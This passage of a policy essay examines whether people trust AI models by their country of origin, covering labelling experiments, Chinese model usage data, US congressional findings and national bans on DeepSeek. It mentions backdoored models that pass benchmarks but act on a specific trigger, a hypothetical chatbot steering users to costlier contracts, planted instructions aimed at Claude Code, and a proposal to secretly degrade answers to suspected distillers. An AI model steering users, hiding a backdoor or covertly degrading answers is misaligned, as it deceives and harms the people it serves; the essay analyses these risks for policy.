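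Experiments that label a text as written by a human or by AI give similar results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. They told some that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI and human labels was −1.0 point (confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8), a more precise estimate than Liu and colleagues could make. Yet in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), average trust in a commenter was 3.69 under a human label and 2.93 under an AI label, so people may well trust a source less and still accept its argument.

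People who weigh a rival model's reasoning on its merits are doing what we would want if the reasoning is sound, but if it is dishonest, their distrust of the developer has not protected them. Liu and colleagues infer that origin labels alone may be weak protection against foreign influence, which matters for proposals to make American firms disclose that their products use Chinese models. This inference goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their chatbot argued politely about subjects on which neither country had much to gain. An American might react quite differently to a "Chinese" model that defended Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

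Liu and colleagues did not run a matching experiment in China, so their result cannot show whether Chinese adults withhold human-like trust from a model with an American label. It also cannot show how people in a third country treat the two labels.

### The missing experiment: varying label and behaviour together

Because GPT-4o behaved the same way throughout, Liu and colleagues could not test whether people notice when a model behaves badly, or whether they forgive it more readily under one country label than another. Testing this requires a two-by-two design, in which researchers vary both the country label and the model's real behaviour, and randomly assign each person to one of the four combinations.

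In a precedent from research on health advice, *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) labelled texts by human professionals and by AI models, sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly. In a survey of 142 people, AI-written texts earned more trust than human-written ones, but texts labelled as human earned more trust than texts labelled as AI. An experiment that varied only the label would have found more trust in texts labelled as human and missed the greater trust in AI-written texts.

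To apply the design to countries, researchers could ask people to choose a phone contract with a chatbot's help. A faithful version recommends the cheapest contract that meets the user's needs, while a steering version recommends a more expensive one that earns the chatbot's developer a commission. Here alignment means serving the user's intentions, and the misconduct is the same whichever country label the chatbot has. Participants then rate their trust in the chatbot from 0 to 100.

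The averages below are invented. They show how three imaginary American publics might respond:

| Invented public | Faithful, American label | Faithful, Chinese label | Steering, American label | Steering, Chinese label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 70 | 62 | 40 | 32 |
| Oblivious | 70 | 62 | 68 | 60 |
| Partisan | 70 | 62 | 60 | 32 |

An experiment that used only the faithful chatbot would produce scores of 70 and 62 for all three publics, so it could not distinguish them. The full design can, because it also includes a steering chatbot. The label effect is the American score minus the Chinese score for the same behaviour, and sensitivity to behaviour is the faithful score minus the steering score under the same label.

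The alert public has a label effect of 8 points and a sensitivity to behaviour of 30, so it is biased but mostly judges what the chatbot does. The oblivious public has the same label effect but a sensitivity of only 2, so its trust hardly depends on what the chatbot does. The partisan public takes 30 points off a "Chinese" chatbot for steering its users and only 10 points off an "American" one. The 20-point difference, which statisticians call an interaction, measures the double standard. Chinese participants could show the same double standard in reverse.

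People may show low sensitivity to behaviour, though, either because they don't care about bad advice or because they can't recognise it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people advice from chatbots that were always right or always wrong on questions about science, logic and probability. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate chatbot 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. Researchers running the phone-contract experiment should therefore tell half the participants, after each choice, which contract was best. If feedback made these participants more sensitive to behaviour, the problem was that people couldn't recognise bad advice.

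Researchers would also need to hide the labels from any AI that scores the transcripts, as Liu and colleagues did. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that labels can change AI models' judgments too. The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner gave one text an agreement score of 95% when the author was described as "a person", but a low score when the author was described as "a person from China". Its stated reason was that the text's condemnation of Russia departed from China's official position.

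The experiment would have to be large, because a double standard is a difference between two differences, and measuring it as precisely as a simple label effect takes about four times as many people. Liu and colleagues needed about 400 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. Detecting a double standard of that size would therefore take about 1,600 participants in each country, and more if researchers wanted to compare people with and without feedback.

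Measuring trust after every round would show whether people use the label as information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone expects an American chatbot to be faithful 80% of the time and a Chinese one 60%, and holds each view as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier recommendations. After ten faithful recommendations from each, the estimates should rise to 90% (18 out of 20) and 80% (16 out of 20). After forty from each, they should reach 96% and 92%, narrowing the gap from the original 20 points to 4. A person whose gap is still 20 points by then is not learning from the chatbots' behaviour, unless they still fear something that choosing phone contracts could never reveal, such as a backdoor.

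## Who uses models from rival countries

Only 13% of Americans told Pew they trusted China to regulate AI effectively, yet American developers and companies use Chinese models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send work to many different models through one account, American firms sent 58% of their tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to Chinese models in mid-July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The two findings are compatible because most people who answer polls don't choose models for companies.

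### What three American companies told Congress

On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had written in April to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

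Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Because $5,000 is a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, the count indicates how many Chinese models it seriously tried, but not how much of its work uses them.

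Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 further on code. House committees found that this became public only after an outside developer identified the base model, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor's own technical report names it.

Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. The committees accept that customers' data is much less likely to go directly to China when a model runs on American servers. That largely answers the objection behind Australia's ban on DeepSeek's hosted products, so the committees must rely on other arguments.

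### The argument about dependence

The committees mainly compare the models to telecoms equipment from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Congress heard a warning about this equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that other companies then buy.

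A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does later, and switching to another model is often easy. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

The argument is much stronger when it concerns future models. Models go out of date within months, so companies that rely on them keep needing new ones. The committees say that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while charging prices that American developers struggle to match. If American developers gave up on open-weight models as a result, their former customers would have no comparable alternative when the Chinese developers raised prices or stopped publishing weights. The committees see early signs of this in some new Chinese licences, which require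 big companies to negotiate their own deals with the developer, and in reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreigners' access to the country's best models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) adds that wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which attracts more adoption.

How worrying this is depends on how close American developers are to giving up. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model placed only tenth in the ranking the committees consulted. But American open-weight models still attract users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B drew about 20 times as many downloads in its first 180 days as the tenth-placed model of similar size. Companies could also go back to closed American models,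 whose weights are private, but that would cost more.

Chinese models could create this dependence without being misaligned, and American models could create it too. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) notes that in 2026 the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, on national security grounds. A German company with a product built on Fable 5 would have suddenly lost access to the model, while a downloaded copy of Kimi would have kept running.

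The committees made 12 recommendations. They want an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic government testing of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow waivers, from federal systems and contract work. The American programme addresses dependence on Chinese models most directly, because it would give companies an alternative.

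In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right about costs. But the committees expect low prices to start American dependence on Chinese AI, so the savings do not rebut their argument.

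### Downloads, tokens and spending

Estimates of how widely people use Chinese models range from about 4% to 89%, depending on what the analyst counts. Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face (2026) published its own download count, and the news site The Decoder reported one from Stanford. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives weekly token counts. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 400 American corporate decision-makers, and two Chinese outlets covered the survey in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026) and *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (凤凰网, 2026).

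| What the analysts counted | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of prominent language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads on Hugging Face | A year, published spring 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| All downloads on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | The Decoder |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | Yicai Global |
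| US companies' spending on open models | September 2026 survey | 89% | 观察者网 |
| US companies' spending on all models | September 2026 survey | About 4% | 凤凰网 |

The download shares differ partly because the analysts counted different sets of models. Lambert and Brand's total of 2.04 billion downloads covers only models from American, Chinese and European organisations. About half of all Hugging Face downloads are of models by individuals or groups with no clear home country, and including these lowers every country's share. In Stanford's count, American models had only 15.8%. Timing also matters, because cumulative downloads of Chinese models grew from 97 million to 1.15 billion in the year to March 2026, and much of that growth came after Stanford's period ended.

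Downloads are also a crude measure of use. Each request for a model's files counts as a download, including requests from automated tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Airbnb, by contrast, could in principle handle its 80,000 daily exchanges with a model it downloaded once. And because the counts sort models by the developer's country rather than the user's, they include downloads of Chinese models by Chinese programmers.

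Token counts come closer to measuring how much work the models do. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Six of the top nine models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion. The Chinese share of 53% in the table is a minimum because it leaves out Chinese models below the top nine. One version of a DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion tokens, nearly a third of the total.

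OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens to agents rather than people chatting, though agents made only 21% of the requests. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so its average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human user. OpenRouter also does not record use of the model developers' own apps and services, such as ChatGPT. The developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare models and switch between them, and they are probably more sensitive to price than most.

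American models are well ahead when measured by spending. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform, which implies that a token from a closed model costs about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. A company that spent the same amount on each kind would therefore seem, in the token figures, to prefer open-weight models by ten to one. OpenRouter's customers spend more on software implementation than on any other task. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came next with 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

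Spending figures have the opposite fault, because they understate the use of cheap models. Menlo's 89% share for Chinese models covers only open models, which received 4% of American companies' spending on models, so Chinese models received about 3.6% of the total. Ramp, a company that handles business payments, found that 6.1% of businesses buying AI paid a platform that serves open models in July 2026. Nolan gives shares of 43.5% for Anthropic and 39.7% for OpenAI. But payments don't always show which model was used. If Airbnb rents ordinary cloud servers to run Qwen, it pays the cloud company, and a programmer who uses Kimi through Cursor pays Cursor.

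### Why use is weak evidence of trust

Price explains a lot of the switching. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* quotes an OpenRouter employee as saying that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lindy, a 25-person startup in San Francisco, was spending more on model access than on payroll when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026. It reported that its costs fell by about 95% while its success rate held steady. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers, kept using them for routine work such as summarising documents, and cut its AI spending by nearly half.

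A company could use a Chinese model while thinking its developer was thoroughly dishonest, provided it checked the results and kept its data on its own servers. It would have functionality trust without human-like trust, a more extreme form of the split Liu and colleagues found in their labelling experiment.

People affected by a model often did not choose it. An Airbnb guest who asks the company's assistant about a refund has no obvious reason to wonder who trained it, so the 80,000 daily exchanges may reflect the judgment of a few engineers. Renaming a model makes its origin harder to see, even when the company discloses it. Thomson Reuters announced that its Thomson-1 model descends from Qwen, and the legal technology firm Harvey announced that it had built Harvey Tenet on Kimi K3, but a client whose lawyer uses either product may not know this.

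Heavy use of a model is some evidence that it is competent, because engineers can test it on their own work before they adopt it, and so have better evidence than most poll respondents. But using it to sort support tickets is unlikely to show them whether it would describe Taiwan fairly or contains a backdoor.

### American models in China

Low recorded use of American models in China is even weaker evidence of distrust, because American companies refuse to sell there. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China either, and in September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies based in China. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help build rival models. Anthropic was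 also judging by country of origin, in this case the customer's. Its ban covers a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for example, regardless of how that company uses Claude.

Many people in China use ChatGPT and Claude anyway, through VPNs, mirror sites and resold accounts. Nobody has a reliable count, since a VPN can make a user in Chengdu look like one in Tokyo. People who go to this trouble evidently value the models, and their choice is a stronger sign of that than a free download would be. But it doesn't necessarily mean they trust the developer. The Shanghai student, for example, divided her questions between ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

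American federal investigators found that major Chinese AI developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and reproduce some of those models' abilities. A developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers must think highly of them, but it need not believe that Anthropic means well.

Western usage records also miss most AI use inside China. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* puts China's total at 140 trillion tokens a day, when OpenRouter was handling about three trillion.

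### Whether warnings change use

American companies' use of Chinese models rose while Congress was investigating it. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens was 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and stayed above 30% every week from 8 February 2026. By July, three months after congressional committees sent their first letters, the share had reached roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Use did not visibly drop after the committees published their findings either. Open-weight models' share of all OpenRouter tokens was 73% in the week of 9 November and 78% in the week of 23 November, though these figures include American models and customers from all countries.

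Cursor shows the clearest sign of an effect. Its developer, Anysphere, told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but it has announced no decision or timetable. It may also have a commercial motive, because SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, owns the model developer xAI. In India, the AI company Sarvam faced a backlash for reselling DeepSeek after winning support to build a national model. Constantin reports the criticism but no loss of customers.

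Scrutiny may change what companies disclose more than what they use. In their letter to DoorDash, the committees cited a public post by Andy Fang, one of its founders. Executives elsewhere may well decide to use Chinese models quietly, which would make the tracing problem worse.

Warnings might slow the adoption of Chinese models even while use keeps rising. No published study seems to have separated the effect of warnings from the underlying growth. Researchers could try by comparing American companies with companies elsewhere that use the same platform and face the same prices. As an invented example, if Chinese models' share of use rose from 50% to 55% among American companies after a warning, but from 50% to 65% among the others, the warning might have kept the share among American companies ten percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Researchers would also have to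 show that the share had been changing at the same rate in both groups before the warning.

In August 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha won enthusiastic reviews from developers over a weekend, before the Chinese company Z.ai confirmed that it had built the model. The release came close to being an accidental but cleaner test of whether learning that a model is Chinese makes developers use it less. But Z.ai renamed the model GLM-5.3-Flash and announced its prices in the same week, so comparing use before and after could not separate the effect of the country from the effect of the prices.

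## Bans and restrictions on foreign models

American companies adopted more Chinese models despite repeated official warnings, but governments can also restrict their use. In December 2025 the US Congress gave the Department of Defense 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. The requirement is in Section 1532 of the annual defence policy law, the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026.

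### What Section 1532 bans

The ban applies to "covered artificial intelligence". The text reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* defines this as any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. It also includes AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%, directly or indirectly. Successor models are covered too, including those DeepSeek has not yet developed.

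Contractors had the same 30 days to stop using covered AI in work on defence contracts. Section 1532 bars a firm that writes radar software for the Pentagon from using DeepSeek for that work, but not from using it for a video game.

The Act is less strict with other Chinese developers. It only required the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance against AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company", and only if he determined that the AI posed a national security risk. A company is covered if it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, if one of those countries has unmitigated control or influence over it, or if it is on either of two US government lists of foreign organisations. Any guidance the Secretary issues also binds contractors.

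Some professional summaries blur this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* both describe a prohibition on AI from all four countries. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* includes the longer list of companies in the definition of covered AI. Under the law's text, the ban covers Alibaba or Moonshot AI only if the Secretary decides that it should. A contractor who relied on the summaries might well stop using Qwen when the law did not require it.

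A model's behaviour in tests does not determine whether it is on the mandatory list. Section 1532 would require the department to remove a DeepSeek model even if it resisted every jailbreak and hijacking attempt and gave a frank account of Tiananmen Square, but would not require anyone to remove a Moonshot model that failed on all of these counts. Test results could influence the Secretary's decision about other companies, but the section neither requires tests nor sets a standard for them.

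The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, testing and analysis that national security requires, counterterrorism and other military operations, and mission-critical functions. He must then take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk. Waivers depend on how much the department needs a model rather than its test results, so the ban would stand even if staff used the testing waiver to examine a DeepSeek model and found nothing wrong with it.

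Section 1533 of the same Act creates a team to write, by June 2027, a framework for assessing AI models across the department, including testing procedures and security requirements. But Section 1532 is not tied to that framework, so meeting the framework's standards would not lift the ban on DeepSeek.

Section 1532 also treats hosted and open-weight models alike. It bans both the DeepSeek phone app and a DeepSeek model running on a computer with no internet connection, though only the app sends data to China. The South Australian and Victorian rules, by contrast, exempt some models that agencies run themselves.

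It is less clear whether the rule covers a DeepSeek model that an American firm has trained further and renamed. Freshfields expects questions about what counts as a "successor", and warns that contractors who wrongly certify compliance could face claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises false statements made to obtain government money. Companies often build renamed Chinese models into their products, so a contractor could break the rule without knowing it.

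### The rest of the US government

Section 6604 of the same Act requires the removal of DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions.

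Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not cover private use, and that agencies may struggle to find DeepSeek's models inside other companies' products. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the order may still influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose.

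DHS acted on a federal council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", but did not specify the security threats, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). Officials may have found a fault in a model, or may have based the order on China's legal power over the company. They may have good reasons that they cannot publish. Without knowing those reasons, nobody outside the government can treat the order as evidence of how DeepSeek's models behave.

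The law behind the order, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is not limited to foreign companies. A federal appeals court relied on a broad reading of it when backing the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, an American company, from its supply chain. A supplier's exclusion is therefore not reliable evidence that officials consider it foreign, let alone that its model is misaligned. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

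Several US states acted long before DHS. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and New York did the same in February. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited both foreign surveillance and censorship, which makes hers one of the few bans based partly on what the model writes.

In June 2025 members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would create a federal list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and bar agencies from buying or using it. A company could get off the list by showing that no adversary controlled it, but not by showing that its model behaved well. Congress had apparently not adopted such a general rule by November 2026. That month, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China were still recommending barring Chinese models from federal systems.

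Congress has another chance to extend the ban beyond DeepSeek in the defence act for fiscal 2027. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October 2026.

The US government has been more cautious about restricting private companies. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation as of October 2026. Americans need a licence to export to the foreign organisations on that list. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that officials were looking for ways to discourage private use without a ban, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing.

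In July 2026 the Department of Defense told contracting officers, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), not to apply the definition of a Chinese military company to Alibaba. This changed Alibaba's status without requiring any change to its Qwen models.

### Why other governments restricted DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within about two weeks Italy, Taiwan and Australia had all restricted the company's products. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the company gave inadequate answers about what data it collected and where the data was stored. Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek because information might leak across the border. Australia's ban was also based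 on concerns about data and the powers of a foreign government.

The Garante had treated an American product similarly in March 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT, mainly over OpenAI's handling of personal data. It let the service return about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. This is some evidence that the regulator was applying a general rule rather than reacting to a product's Chinese origin.

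South Korea's restriction was also temporary. Its privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app in February 2025, and the app returned in April after the company revised its privacy terms. DeepSeek could end this restriction by changing its conduct, which it cannot do under Section 1532. However, the restriction concerned how the company handled data, not how the model answered.

Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful in June 2025, because the company had not shown that data sent to China would be protected as EU law requires. Apple and Google were left to decide whether to remove it. In July, the Czech government barred state bodies from using DeepSeek's products after its cybersecurity agency warned about data transfers and China's legal powers. The warning did not cover open models run locally without contact with DeepSeek's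 servers.

These governments were mostly responding to the same facts about DeepSeek's servers and Chinese law, so their agreement mainly shows that concern about data is widespread.

### China's rules and American models

China regulates how AI models behave. Its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes a close resemblance between this system and the American government's recent push to test powerful models.

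For the assessment, a standard published by a Chinese government committee in 2024 requires a provider to have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples from these, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that refused every question about China would fail. In a further sample, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standard's list of unacceptable content begins with violations of core socialist values.

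This assessment measures alignment with the Chinese state's intentions, so a full account of the 1989 protests would count against a model, although it would count in the model's favour in CAISI's test of party talking points.

An American developer could in principle pass China's review by training its model to follow the rules. China has approved no American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, but American companies officially don't allow access from China, so the lack of approvals does not show that any of their models failed. The 2024 standard also required providers who built on someone else's base model to use a registered one, which kept American open-weight models out of public services. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that use a model internally without offering it to the public.

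Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese authorities have implicitly tolerated researchers and company experts who use American models through overseas proxies. But more recently they told Chinese users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow American surveillance. This objection concerns data security, much like Australia's objection to DeepSeek.

Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, suggests other reasons why Beijing may distrust foreign models. The supplier could cut off access in a crisis, and the models can carry their designers' worldviews or perhaps contain behaviour that the developer can trigger. American officials raise all these worries about Chinese models. Both governments could be right, since the same risks could arise with either country's models.

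### Europe and American suppliers

European governments have begun to favour domestic suppliers for some public work. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced plans to develop AI for their public administrations with the French developer Mistral and the German software company SAP. The French armed forces ministry has also made a framework agreement with Mistral. The stated purpose of these steps is to reduce dependence, and none of them bans American models.

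That argument grew stronger in June 2026, when US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Legal control is also a concern with American suppliers, because US law can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

The measures compare as follows. "Ownership" here includes a foreign state's legal control over the developer.

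| Who acted | What the measure restricts | Hosted app or weights | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, for the Defense Department | DeepSeek and High Flyer AI in military systems and contract work | Both | Ownership |
| DHS, for civilian agencies | DeepSeek products and others built with them | Both | Unspecified security risk |
| New York State | DeepSeek on state devices | Hosted app | Data and behaviour (censorship) |
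| Australia | DeepSeek products on federal systems | Hosted products | Data and ownership |
| Italy | DeepSeek's processing of Italians' data | Hosted app | Data |
| Taiwan | Use of DeepSeek by public bodies and critical infrastructure | No clear distinction | Data |
| South Korea (since lifted) | New downloads of DeepSeek | Hosted app | Data |
| Berlin's data regulator | DeepSeek's listing in app stores | Hosted app | Data |
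| Czechia | Use of DeepSeek by state bodies | Hosted products | Data and ownership |
| China, registration rules | Unregistered AI services for the public | Both | Behaviour |
| China, advice on Anthropic | Use of Anthropic's models | Hosted | Data |
| France and Germany | Nothing, but they favour European suppliers | Both | Dependence |

### How officials describe each other's models

In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but call these campaigns "malicious" and say they are the core of the companies'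 development strategy.

According to the advisory, MiniMax used planted instructions to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither could have helped train the original R1, only later versions.

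The accusations concern how developers obtained training data. If they are all correct, they give reason to doubt the developers' honesty towards American companies, but they do not show whether Kimi K3 is aligned, including whether it steers its users or resists hijacking. Copying might make a Chinese model behave more like Claude in some ways, but it may have little effect on what the model refuses, because the companies mostly wanted coding and reasoning skills.

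The agencies recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful, which gives Chinese users their own reason to distrust American models. An engineer in Shenzhen who reaches Claude through a proxy cannot tell whether its developer has mistaken her for a distiller and made her answers worse. The policy may be a reasonable defence against copying, but it means that a model's behaviour can depend on who its developer thinks the user is.

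Congress and the White House have treated distillation mainly as theft. In April 2026 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation the next day.

US officials have also considered using the country label to discourage people from using Chinese models. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was weighing a rule to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The report, carried by the Jerusalem Post as *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*, describes a "name and shame" campaign intended to reduce reliance on these models without new restrictions on their use.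 The Chinese embassy replied that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology.

Disclosure would help customers who care about dependence or about where a model comes from. But an Airbnb guest who read the notice "this assistant uses Qwen" would not learn that the assistant runs on American servers or how it did in security tests. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that such labels would be meaningless without public test results.

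A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Accurate publicity about the faults of only one country's models can still mislead. Suppose that 12 of 100 attempts to hijack a Chinese model succeed, compared with 10 of 100 for an American model. Someone who hears only the Chinese figure may think that switching to the American model would remove the risk, when it would reduce it by only a sixth.

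Chinese commentary can be just as quick to ignore the evidence. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a CNAS report published in June, set out the security risks of advanced Chinese AI. The Chinese magazine 文化纵横 published a translation, carried in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), with a preface that attributes the report to "hawks". The preface says that the various security threats ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China, and that the report does not represent objective fact.

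The preface also argues that Washington has long been able to use the world's dependence on American technology as a weapon, as when it restricted Russia's access to some software after the invasion of Ukraine. That dependence is a fair concern, but it doesn't affect whether the report's figures are right. Huxiu also carries the report's claim that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful cybersecurity requests less than half as often as two American models. A sceptical reader in China could check that figure by running the tests, whatever the author's motives.

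### The case for banning by origin

Bans based on a model's country of origin make most sense when the worry is what a rival state could make the developer do. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. The software had privileged access to users' computers, so the department considered the risk unacceptable however well the product worked. The same reasoning applies to a hosted model, because the developer could replace it on its government's orders after an agency had tested it and found no fault.

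A downloaded model does not change in this way, so the argument for restricting it depends on faults that tests can miss. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways ordinary evaluations do not detect. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a compromised model could pass leading safety benchmarks because its flaw appears only with a very specific input.

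How much a model's country of origin should matter depends on the use. As an invented example, suppose a Chinese model is 0.1 percentage points more likely than an American one to contain a backdoor. If a backdoor in a weapons network would cost $10 billion, the extra risk costs $10 million on average, so it makes sense to pay $1 million more for an American model. Paying that much more for a hotel-booking assistant would not make sense if a backdoor there would cost $20 million, because the extra risk would cost only $20,000 on average. Nobody has measured the difference in probability, but even a tiny one could justify a ban on military use without justifying a general ban.

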